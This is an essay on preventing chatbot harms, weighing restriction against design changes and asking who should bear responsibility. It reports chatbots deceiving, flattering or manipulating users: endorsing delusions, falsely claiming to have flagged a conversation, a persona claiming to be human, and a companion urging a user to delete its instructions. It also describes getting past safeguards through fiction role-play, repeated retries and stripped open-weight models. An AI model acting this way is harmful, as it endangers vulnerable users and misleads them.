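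Looking for high-risk people can hide the cause of a disease. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose argued, studies comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would make the disease look genetic. Similarly, if almost every user talks to a sycophantic chatbot, comparing harmed and unharmed users may identify illness and isolation as risk factors but miss the effect of sycophancy. To find that effect, researchers would need to compare users of different chatbots, or of different versions of the same one.

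In *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), the epidemiologist Michael Marmot uses unclean water to illustrate the practical consequences. A researcher who studies why one child in a village falls ill and another does not may advise families to boil their water, while one who compares villages may recommend a clean water supply, which also protects families who never hear the advice.

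### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Over a year, 1% of them face a 50 in 10,000 risk of severe harm, and the other 99% face a risk of 2 in 10,000. The operator can either bar 80% of the high-risk group or redesign the chatbot to cut everyone's risk by 30%.

| Group | Users | Cases with no action | Cases the restriction prevents | Cases the design change prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
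| High risk | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 198 | 0 | 59 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 248 | 40 | 74 |

The design change prevents almost twice as many cases as the restriction. Even a restriction that excluded every high-risk user would prevent only 50. The figure of 40 is a maximum, because some barred users may come to harm on another chatbot.

Which option prevents more cases depends on the risk to everyone else. If that risk is *r* in 10,000, they have 99*r* cases, and the design change prevents 0.3 × (50 + 99*r) cases across both groups. The restriction prevents 40 cases, which is more than the design change prevents when *r* is below about 0.84.

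A simpler way to compare the two is to multiply the high-risk group's share of all cases by the share of that group the operator can exclude. If the result is larger than the design change's cut in risk, restriction prevents more cases. In the example, the high-risk group has 20% of the cases and the operator can exclude 80% of the group, so the result is 16%, less than the design change's 30%. Restriction would prevent more cases only if the group had more than 37.5% of them.

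The design change also helps vulnerable users without anyone having to identify them. If it cuts both groups' risk by the same proportion, a high-risk user's risk falls from 50 in 10,000 to 35, and an ordinary user's from 2 to 1.4. But someone whose delusions began before they used a chatbot may benefit less, because their illness can get worse even without a chatbot.

An operator could also do both. Barring 80% of the high-risk group and cutting the remaining risk by 30% would prevent about 102 cases. Rose thought the two strategies seldom compete, but that finding and controlling the causes of disease should come first. In *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?* (Burns, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also rejects "an either-or conversation" about chatbots. She would rather discuss which features and uses of data need rules.

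### The missing numbers

Nobody knows the real values of the quantities in this example. The most important are the share of severe cases that come from people an operator could identify, and how much a design change would reduce actual harm. Nobody knows how many excluded users would come to harm elsewhere, either.

The reports to the Human Line Project show how much the first of these matters. Of the first-hand accounts, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. If the same share of all severe cases involved a diagnosis, and an operator could exclude 80% of users with one, restriction would prevent up to 44% of cases, more than a design change that cut risk by 30%. But the operator would have to exclude most people with any diagnosis, probably a far larger group than 1% of users. Also, the people who contact a support group may not be typical of severe cases.

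The effect of redesign is just as uncertain. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions about 97% less often than GPT-4o, but this does not mean it causes 97% less harm. Some users would have become ill anyway, and the replies that still endorse delusions may go to the people they affect most.

Data from the companies may not settle these questions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, says AI companies are more likely to publish material that makes them look good. In *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to measure what happens to people after a conversation, such as how certain they are of their beliefs, how well they sleep and whether they feel an urge to continue. They also want a system that lets people consent to donate their transcripts, which researchers could then link to health outcomes.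 If those records included earlier diagnoses, they could show how many severe cases come from people with a known illness.

### The cost to everyone else

Counting cases leaves out how each measure burdens the people it affects. Stephen John, a philosopher of public health, notes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that Rose's reasoning can justify controversial policies that may do little for each individual, such as minimum alcohol prices.

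In the example, the restriction bars 8,000 people to prevent 40 cases, or 200 people per case. The design change affects a million people to prevent 74 cases, or about 13,400 people per case. The design change therefore imposes a smaller burden per case prevented only if it burdens each user less than about 1/67 as much as losing the chatbot would. In practice, restriction would compare less favourably, because a detector would also flag many low-risk users.

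Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose a test for weighing such costs. They call a policy "asymmetric paternalism" if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else. In simplified form, a policy is worthwhile if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *I* + *C*

Here *p* is the share of people who make the mistake, *B* is the average benefit to each of them, *I* is the average burden on each of the others, and *C* is the cost per person of carrying out the policy, including any lost profit. A pension plan that enrols employees automatically but lets them leave should pass easily, because it helps people who would never get round to joining and takes a few minutes of the others' time.

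For chatbots, a design change benefits people who would otherwise come to severe harm, whether or not they have made a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preventing one case is worth $1 million and that a design change prevents 30% of cases. The 248 cases in the example are then a loss of $248 per user per year, and the change is worth about $74 per user.

Reducing sycophancy would probably pass the test, because the chatbot would keep most of its uses and many ordinary users would gain from more honest advice. If the change cost the average user $5 a year, it would need to cut risk by only about 2% to pass. At that cost, it could be worthwhile even if sycophancy caused only a small part of the harm, though Ambrose warns policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy".

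Making chatbots less sycophantic for everyone would take away something many users like. People tend to rate sycophantic replies highly, and many users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model they found colder. But perhaps the loss should count for less when someone enjoys a chatbot's praise only because they think it is accurate, since they might not want it if they knew otherwise. A user who knows the praise is empty and enjoys it anyway has a better claim to have lost something.

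Removing memory is harder to justify. Suppose that users without it spend an extra ten minutes a week repeating themselves, and that their time is worth $15 an hour. This would cost each of them $130 a year, so the change would have to cut risk by more than half to be worthwhile. If preventing a case were worth $10 million, a cut of about 5% would be enough. Whether to remove memory therefore depends heavily on values that nobody has settled, and the evidence that memory causes harm is weak.

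An operator could instead turn memory off by default and let users turn it back on. People who value memory could do this in a few seconds, but the default would protect fewer people, because someone attached to a chatbot would have a strong reason to turn memory on.

When a change affects so many people, rare side effects matter. Rose describes a trial in which a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused fatal complications in only about one in 1,000 people per year. If a design change seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 100 of the million users in the example, more than the 74 it protected.

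Rose therefore wanted stronger evidence for measures that add something new than for measures that remove an abnormal exposure. By that reasoning, an operator needs less proof to stop a chatbot from flattering people than to have it alert relatives or end conversations about suicide. The distinction is imperfect, since training a model to flatter less can change its other behaviour.

Some restrictions can also pass the test. Ambrose proposes an optional "child flag" that parents could set on a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for children. Adults would not have to prove their age, so the burden on them would be close to zero. But the flag would protect only children whose parents set it, and it would not stop a chatbot from encouraging dependence without producing restricted content.

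### Whom each measure could have reached

The table gives judgements on whether four measures could have reached the five people whose cases opened this discussion. "Reached" means that the measure would have applied to their situation in time to help, not that it would have saved them. The judgements rely partly on allegations that no court has tested.

| Person | Age check | Distress detection | Warning | Design change |
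|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Yes, unless he evaded it | Probably, because he confided suicidal thoughts | Possibly through his mother, who says she would have kept him off the app | Yes, by ruling out romantic and therapist roles and referring him to human help |
| Adam Raine, 16 | Yes, if it covered general-purpose chatbots | Yes, since OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 messages | Yes, but OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him to help more than 100 times | Yes, by preventing the validation his parents allege |
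| Allan Brooks, 47 | No | Possibly, from his very long sessions | Unlikely, because he doubted the chatbot and continued | Yes, through less agreement and shorter sessions |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | No | Possibly, if software recognised his paranoia | Unlikely, if he did not recognise his illness | Yes, by not affirming his beliefs, though his decline reportedly began before ChatGPT existed |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, 76 | No | Unlikely, because the danger was a romantic invitation | Doubtful, because the persona told him it was real | Yes, by ruling out claims to be human and invitations to meet |

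Age checks could have reached only the two minors, while design changes could have reached all five people. But this comparison overstates the advantage of design changes, because they include many measures and we can pick the right one for each person in hindsight. Less sycophancy would have mattered most for Brooks and Soelberg, and a rule against claiming to be human for Wongbandue. To protect all five, the operators would have needed to make several changes before they knew about any of these cases. The five people are also not a representative sample, so the table can't show what share of all harm each measure would prevent.

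Brooks's case shows why a warning may fail even with a sceptical user. In case summaries for a psychiatry podcast, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT to confirm that his discovery was real, and that it reassured him more than fifty times. Fortune reports that ChatGPT also repeatedly and falsely told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. A working button for reporting the conversation to a person would have been more useful to him than another warning.

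His case also suggests that detection software is better used to check the chatbot's replies than to identify vulnerable users. Adler later analysed the conversation with classifiers from a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies reinforced the delusion, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*. An operator can check replies without deciding whether the user is ill. A false alarm may spoil a harmless reply, but it does not lock anyone out of the chatbot.

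### Bans as recalls

Restriction can also be a way to force a redesign. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that a ban on companion chatbots for minors works like a product recall. A car recalled for faulty brakes can return to the road once it is repaired, and a companion chatbot could return to children once its operator had made it safe.

Bernstein's argument has four main steps:

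1. Companion chatbots harm children through weak safeguards, through features that create dependence, and by replacing the human relationships in which children learn social skills.
2. Most laws address only the lack of safeguards, while keeping children away from these chatbots addresses all three harms.
3. Competition prevents companies from fixing the problem alone, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to its rivals. A rule that covers every company removes this disadvantage.
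4. Drug companies must prove that a product is safe before selling it, and companion chatbot companies should have to do the same. For chatbots already on the market, a recall is the most urgent tool.

Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies act because a regulator could force them to. Carmakers can now carry out some recalls by sending a software update to every affected car. A chatbot operator could similarly disable a harmful feature on every account without users having to do anything.

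This argument resembles Rose's view that protecting high-risk people is a temporary measure, necessary until someone can remove the cause. The argument is appealing because it puts the burden on the company and gives the company a reason to improve the product. But a real recall requires a safety standard and someone to decide whether a company has met it.

### How well the comparison works

Bernstein treats both the GUARD Act and New York's bill as recalls. New York's fits the description better, because under the law that resulted, an operator can serve minors once it removes the forbidden features, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) called the bill a ban. The GUARD Act would ban chatbots that simulate companionship, so an operator could serve minors only by no longer offering them a companion, even if evidence showed that a particular companion was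 safe. Bernstein acknowledges that no agency yet has the authority to recall companion chatbots. Her framework can't work until an existing or new agency does.

The safety standard is a harder problem. Engineers can test whether a repaired brake works, but Bernstein would require operators to show that a chatbot does not disrupt children's social development, which could take years of research. She points out that regulators' decisions need not be final. More than a third of drug applications receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But a drug company normally knows which outcomes it has to measure, while researchers have no agreed test for whether a chatbot disrupts social development, so a temporary recall could easily become permanent.

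A chatbot that is honest, avoids flattery and refers people to help could still replace friends because it is pleasant and always available. If this danger is serious, redesign may not remove it, and the argument about human relationships supports a lasting age limit rather than a recall. If it is not serious, lawmakers could require a safer design without first recalling the product.

The evidence for this danger is limited. Bernstein notes that young Americans' time with friends in person fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but much of that decline came before companion chatbots were popular. She also cites early research linking strong attachment to chatbots with poorer social skills, though lonely or socially anxious teenagers may be more likely to become attached in the first place.

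The comparison is weakest for adults. A carmaker that finds faulty brakes repairs them for drivers of every age. If sycophancy is a defect, adults are using the same defective product as children. Bernstein accepts that recalls could extend to chatbots for adults that lack safeguards, encourage suicide or induce psychosis, but the laws she defends cover only children, so they would not have protected Brooks, Soelberg or Wongbandue.

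Critics also argue that children will evade a ban. Burns cites research showing that more than 85% of Australian children under 16 still used social media platforms covered by the country's ban. Half used their own accounts, and very few had to provide official identification. These figures suggest lax checks at least as much as determined evasion, which supports Bernstein's reply that the law should penalise companies that let children in. She also proposes that app stores remove the apps of foreign companies that ignore the rules, and that payment companies stop serving them. This would make most apps harder to get, but it would not affect open-weight models.

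Other objections concern the rights of families. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a panel that the GUARD Act gives parents no way to let a 17-year-old use a companion chatbot, Burns reports. Bernstein opposes parental consent because children routinely get around parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them. These are good reasons to doubt consent systems for young children, but weaker reasons to overrule a parent who has thought carefully and decided to let a 17-year-old use a companion chatbot.

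On the same panel, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the Act was "uniquely vulnerable" to a First Amendment challenge. Bernstein replies that human-like features and sycophancy are functional design, and that courts have so far declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech. The second claim makes the law sound more settled than it is, because the judge in Megan Garcia's case left open whether chatbot output is protected. A court would look at what the law restricts, so calling a ban a recall would not change the answer.

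Bernstein's best argument for acting soon is that users' attachment makes later changes more painful, as it did for some when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. That distress is also a reason to phase in a recall, by barring new accounts immediately but giving existing users notice and support before their access ends.

Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, another think tank, would rather rule out the most extreme proposals and watch how the products develop, because companies have a strong incentive to avoid causing harm. Bernstein replies that every month of delay turns all users into test subjects. Withrow's view is more plausible for the largest general-purpose assistants, some of which have become much less likely to endorse delusions, than for companion apps such as Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, which did not refer users to crisis support when they detected self-harm. Operators could add those referrals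 without waiting for research on children's social development, so a recall of these apps could start with that requirement, which operators already know how to meet.

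## Who should bear responsibility

Every way of preventing harm requires work from someone. Operators carry out recalls, families manage parental controls, and users have to heed warnings. Who should do this work is a separate question from who caused the last injury or who was to blame for it, although people often decide it by asking those questions.

### Cause, blame and the task of prevention

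In Shah and Morrin's case of the man who became psychotic after taking several drugs, the questions of what caused the harm, who is to blame and who should prevent it from happening again have different answers. The drugs, more than ChatGPT, were the likely cause. If anyone is to blame, it is arguably the man, who chose to take them, although he did not choose to become psychotic. But ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking his medication. To protect the next patient from such a reply, OpenAI has to change how ChatGPT responds. It can do that even if ChatGPT did not make this man ill and no one at the company behaved badly.

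The amount someone owes can also be out of proportion to the blame they deserve. In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating compares two equally careless people he calls Fortune and Fate. Only Fate injures someone, so only Fate owes a ruinous sum, although both deserve the same blame.

The political philosopher David Miller thinks somebody must always have the task of relieving suffering that can be relieved. The philosopher Thom Brooks quotes him as calling it "morally intolerable" to let such suffering continue. Miller was writing about poor nations. In a thesis on his theory, Daniel Dzah lists six factors that Miller would weigh in choosing who should help. They include causing the harm, being morally responsible for it, being able to help and having benefited. A party can therefore have the task without having caused the harm or deserving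 blame for it.

### Three grounds for assigning the task

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that economic efficiency means minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a company could prevent a $100 loss by spending $10, while the person at risk would have to spend $40. If the company must pay for the loss, it will spend the $10. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits a 1970 book by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with supplying the language of the whole debate.

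Often nobody knows who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily get that party to act. A chatbot operator, for example, can renegotiate with the company that supplies its model much more easily than a million users can. Calabresi and Melamed also consider the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice, which they treat separately from efficiency.

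Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) bases responsibility on dependence instead of cost. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on the book, he argues that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to our choices or dependent on them. These responsibilities don't require a promise or contract. Another post, *Parental Responsibility*, gives his example of parents, who generally don't choose their children as they would business partners but still owe them protection. By the same reasoning, an operator can't escape responsibility for a dependent user by stating in its terms that the chatbot is not a therapist.

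A third principle is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, traces the modern version to workers' compensation laws of around 1900, which made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. He argues that an activity should bear the costs of its characteristic accidents, and that everyone who benefits from the activity should share those costs. Otherwise, when an accident is nobody's fault, the victims bear the losses alone.

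The profit principle is a better guide to who should pay than to who should take precautions. Keating thinks it can be fair to make a business pay even if that makes no one safer. He also acknowledges that the principle is disputed. It had been under sustained attack for two decades when he wrote.

### Applying the grounds

| Party | Can it avoid the harm cheaply? | Do users depend on its choices? | Does it profit from the risk? |
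|---|---|---|---|
| Adult user | Yes while well, by limiting use, but much less in a crisis | The user's choices mainly affect the user | No, though the user benefits from the product |
| Parents | Partly, because they know the child but see few conversations | Yes, if the user is their child | No |
| Operator | Yes, for memory, session length, instructions and crisis referrals | Yes, especially if they are attached to the chatbot | Yes |
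| Model developer | Yes, for sycophancy learned in training | Yes, though often through another company | Usually, unless it gives the model away |
| Clinicians | Only for patients, by asking about chatbots | Yes, if the user is a patient | No |
| The state | It can't change a chatbot itself but can make every company do so | Yes, for rules that no individual can make | Not directly |

The case for holding operators and model developers responsible is the strongest on all three grounds. OpenAI is both, so the distinction hardly matters for ChatGPT, but it matters more for a small companion app that runs on another company's model. The app's maker can write extra instructions, but these only partly fixed the weaker models in the tests described earlier. The developer can retrain the model once and protect the users of every app built on it. Under Calabresi's rule, the developer would then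 be responsible for reducing sycophancy, and the app's maker for what it adds, such as a romantic persona or a message that discourages goodbyes.

Clinicians can do little for most users, but they can easily ask their patients about chatbots. The Danish clinicians whose notes mentioned chatbots did not routinely ask. Governments can impose rules on every company at once, and American legislatures have started to do so. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced across the country in 2026, of which 16 became law.

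### The case for putting the main burden on operators

Supporters of operator responsibility argue that operators control the design, see patterns that no user sees, and profit, and that users in crisis cannot protect themselves.

Operators clearly have more control than users. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days, which users could not have done, however careful they were. Operators' control is incomplete, because nobody writes a chatbot's individual replies and users steer the conversation, but users often have even less. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One described a companion on the app Nomi that spontaneously developed a sexual fetish. The user tried every remedy suggested on Reddit, failed to stop it and deleted the companion. When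 others complained, the user said, the lead developer suggested that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves.

Eom and colleagues conclude that responsibility in these products "runs inversely to control", meaning that those with less control bear more of it. This conclusion is based on users' experiences, and the companies may give a different account of the complaints. Still, while an operator with incomplete control shouldn't be expected to prevent every harm, that doesn't justify shifting the task to someone with even less control.

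The second premise is that operators have more information than users. A user knows only their own relationship with a chatbot, while an operator can compare millions and notice that an update has made dangerous replies more common. The operator also knows how often and how long each person chats, which is useful because in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), child psychology experts judged the risk of dependence and self-harm by frequency and duration, while parents tended to react to a single alarming event.

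An operator sees only what people type. A relative may notice that someone has stopped eating or lost a job, but an operator could learn this only by intruding on every user's privacy. Improving a chatbot's design doesn't require such knowledge, because an operator can measure sycophancy in a sample of conversations. In an emergency, however, somebody has to notice that a particular person needs help, so relatives and clinicians still bear an important part of the responsibility.

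Operators' profits are a reason for them to pay and for outsiders to distrust their judgement. Eom and colleagues argue that companion apps sell continuity, since subscriptions often buy better memory or unlimited messages. This means a user's attachment brings in revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to improve "user retention". It also says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

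One objection is that users benefit too, and a company will pass its costs on to millions of people whom the chatbot never harmed. This result is acceptable under Keating's theory. If injuries cost $100 million a year and a chatbot has 50 million subscribers, charging each subscriber an extra $2 a year would cover losses that would otherwise fall on a few families. This reply is less convincing if most users pay nothing, because the operator can't recover the cost by raising their fees and may restrict their access instead.

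A person in crisis can't be the main safeguard, because someone who believes that a chatbot is divine will not reliably check its claims. Making the chatbot less sycophantic protects that person without asking anyone else to prove that they are competent. Critics can point out that almost all users are well and that treating them as patients insults them. This objection has more force against measures such as mandatory emergency contacts, which burden every adult, than against redesign.

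Users who are not in crisis may also struggle to act on what they know. People in Eom's study described their chatbots as flatterers and recognised their own dependence ("I am not blind", one said), but kept using the chatbots. This might show that awareness is weak protection, or that they had weighed the risks and thought the relationship worth having. The researchers recruited through Reddit communities for AI companionship, so they probably missed people who recognised the danger and left. The interviews therefore can't show how often awareness protects users.

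Together, the premises are good reasons to give operators most of the work of designing a safer product. They are weaker reasons to have operators watch over individuals, and they do not show that any particular precaution works.

### The case for users and families

*Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and writers at the Cato Institute would leave more of these decisions to parents and informed users.

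Cato first argues that families have different values. A child might ask a chatbot who Jesus is or why a friend has two fathers, and no single answer will suit every family. The same reply can also affect people differently. Advice on how many calories to eat may help one teenager start healthy habits and harm another who is recovering from an eating disorder.

This argument is persuasive about sensitive topics, but much less so about a chatbot that confirms a teenager's delusion, because families hardly disagree about that. A defender could say that lawmakers can't write a rule against confirming delusions without also restricting discussion of sensitive topics, and New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" suggests that this worry is reasonable. But the worry supports careful drafting, or a general duty of care that leaves the details to the operator.

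Families also have tools, such as linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a child's, switching off one-to-one chats with Meta's AI characters, or limiting time on the whole device. However, parents often miss gradual changes in their children, and ChatGPT's alerts to parents were unreliable in the tests described earlier. Cato accepts that teenagers can get around controls but argues that government mandates would not solve this problem. That is largely true of age limits, but teenagers can't switch off changes to the model itself. Adults like Allan Brooks usually have nobody who could set controls for them.

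Cato also expects companies to build the protections that customers want. But participants in experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots, so competition may reward sycophancy. Customers also cannot demand protection from a risk they don't know about. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) notes that tobacco companies knew smoking was addictive and harmful but publicly denied it. No court has found that a chatbot company did the same, though nine states allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Even people who want users to decide for themselves should therefore want operators to publish their test results. Cato prefers public education, such as the proposed federal AWARE Act, which would direct agencies to produce guidance for parents and children. That guidance would be much more useful if it could draw on operators' results.

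The most serious argument against heavy duties is that they would take away help. Reason cites a study of women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Scores on two symptom scales fell by 30% and 35% among those who used a chatbot called Friend every day, and by 45% and 50% among those who had psychotherapy three times a week. Therapy did better, but most people can't get three sessions a week, especially in a war. But Reason mentions no untreated group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A chatbot for anxiety may also differ a lot from a romantic companion.

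Safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed said ChatGPT's switch to a safety mode, with a changed tone and a blue badge, felt "like a punishment". Others disliked filters that interrupted harmless conversations about women's sexual health. Cato adds that duties tied to age create new dangers, citing a breach at the chat service Discord that exposed about 70,000 identity documents collected under a British age-check law.

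These drawbacks depend on what a duty requires. Requiring operators to exclude distressed users, or to refuse to discuss self-harm at all, may well remove help, but requiring them to respond competently to distress would not. Cato itself warns that a ban on discussing self-harm could stop a chatbot from directing someone to support, which is a reason to require good replies rather than prohibit the topic.

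Most people also don't seem to want families to have the main responsibility. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,454 Canadians surveyed held AI companies primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, while 12% chose parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% government. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports that 90% of Americans want AI companies to have a legal duty of loyalty to users.

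DOAR (2026), a firm that advises trial lawyers, found that two-thirds of 1,010 potential American jurors would hold companies responsible when a chatbot plays a role in a suicide. People familiar with AI were less likely to do so, perhaps because they understand its limits better or because they like the product more. A poll can't show who ought to be responsible for preventing harm, and people may be less supportive of a duty once they see how it would burden them.

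### An adult who calls the conversation fiction

Suppose a 38-year-old man tells a chatbot that strangers are following him. It replies calmly and suggests he talk to a doctor. He then says he is writing a novel about a man in this situation and asks the chatbot to play a friend who confirms everything. The chatbot agrees, and after a month he believes the story.

An older article on product liability, also from the Cato Institute, describes the traditional legal rule that someone who deliberately took a known risk, or one that was "open and obvious", bore the loss alone. This man misled the chatbot to get past a safeguard, and an operator that distrusted every novelist would deprive many people of a valuable use.

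The answer is reasonable if he was well and understood the danger. But he may have been ill before he mentioned a novel, and few people know that role-play can strengthen a delusion. Calabresi and Melamed observe that the law can let people sell their houses, but not while they are drunk or incompetent. A user's decision to give up a safeguard could likewise count unless he was psychotic when he made it.

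Who can most easily avoid the harm also changes as the conversation goes on. On the first day, the man can avoid it by being honest, and the operator has no good way to tell him from a novelist. By the third week, the "novel" may include his real street and employer, and he may be asking whether he should leave town tonight. By then, the operator could have the chatbot step out of the story and ask how he is. An operator that offers role-play can also predict that some users will falsely claim to be writing fiction, so under Keating's principle the resulting injuries would count as a cost of the business.

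How hard the man had to work to get past the safeguards also matters. One of Eom's interviewees said that some services refuse a request at first but comply after the user presses "retry" four or five times. A user who gets past a safeguard that weak has done nothing extraordinary.

A letter in Issues in Science and Technology, co-written by Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, offers a possible way to divide responsibility. Children would choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of a conversation and could not change it partway through. The operator would have different duties for each role. If an operator extended this to adults, the man could not turn a conversation about his fears into a story halfway through, but he could still start a new conversation and lie. If the operator had also built in reasonable checks, the man would then be responsible for the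 deception to the extent that he was well enough to understand it.

### A model run at home

Now suppose the same man downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, as two of Eom's interviewees did with their companions. No company can see the conversations or end them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one once they spread, and that users can easily disable an open model's safeguards. People have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to do this.

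Most of the argument for operator responsibility fails because, after release, no company controls the design or sees patterns of use, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. The only premise that still holds is that a person in crisis can't protect himself, and we can't infer from it who could protect him.

Users who build or modify their own AI companions take over the operator's role, but may not be well placed to perform it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had done this, nine of whom described their companions as romantic partners. Six had no earlier programming experience. One made her files read-only after the companion had damaged some of them. Another deleted much of her companion's written instructions at the companion's "strong suggestion". These companions ran on general-purpose models, sometimes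 through a company's ordinary app, so an operator was often still involved. If a user ran the model at home, nobody else would be involved when her attachment began to affect the settings.

The developer still has one good opportunity to prevent harm, before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving auditors full access and releasing a model to progressively larger groups. It adds that removing harmful examples from the training data is ten times more effective against later tampering than adding defences afterwards. Sycophancy is harder to filter out because it isn't confined to particular topics, so developers would mostly have to change which replies they reward. This could still be worthwhile, because small open-weight models often confirmed delusions in the tests described earlier, and many people run models unmodified.

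Other parties can help in limited ways. Websites that host models can remove versions modified for harmful purposes. Developers can attach licences and acceptable-use policies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends strengthening these, but a rule against harmful use does little when the person at risk is the user. Feng and colleagues propose that the people who write companion software enforce limits in code, since a model may fail to follow a written instruction. For example, the software could store a user's request not to receive messages as a fixed rule.

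This case may become more common. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that methods for reducing their risks were immature.

Goodin's later paper, *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), argues that special responsibilities are a way of dividing up duties that everyone shares. A state normally protects its own citizens, but refugees have no state to protect them, so others must help. Similarly, a man alone with a model on his own computer has no operator to protect him, so his relatives, his doctor and the public services that run crisis lines would all have some duty to him. Without an operator's records, they would have to notice the change in him.
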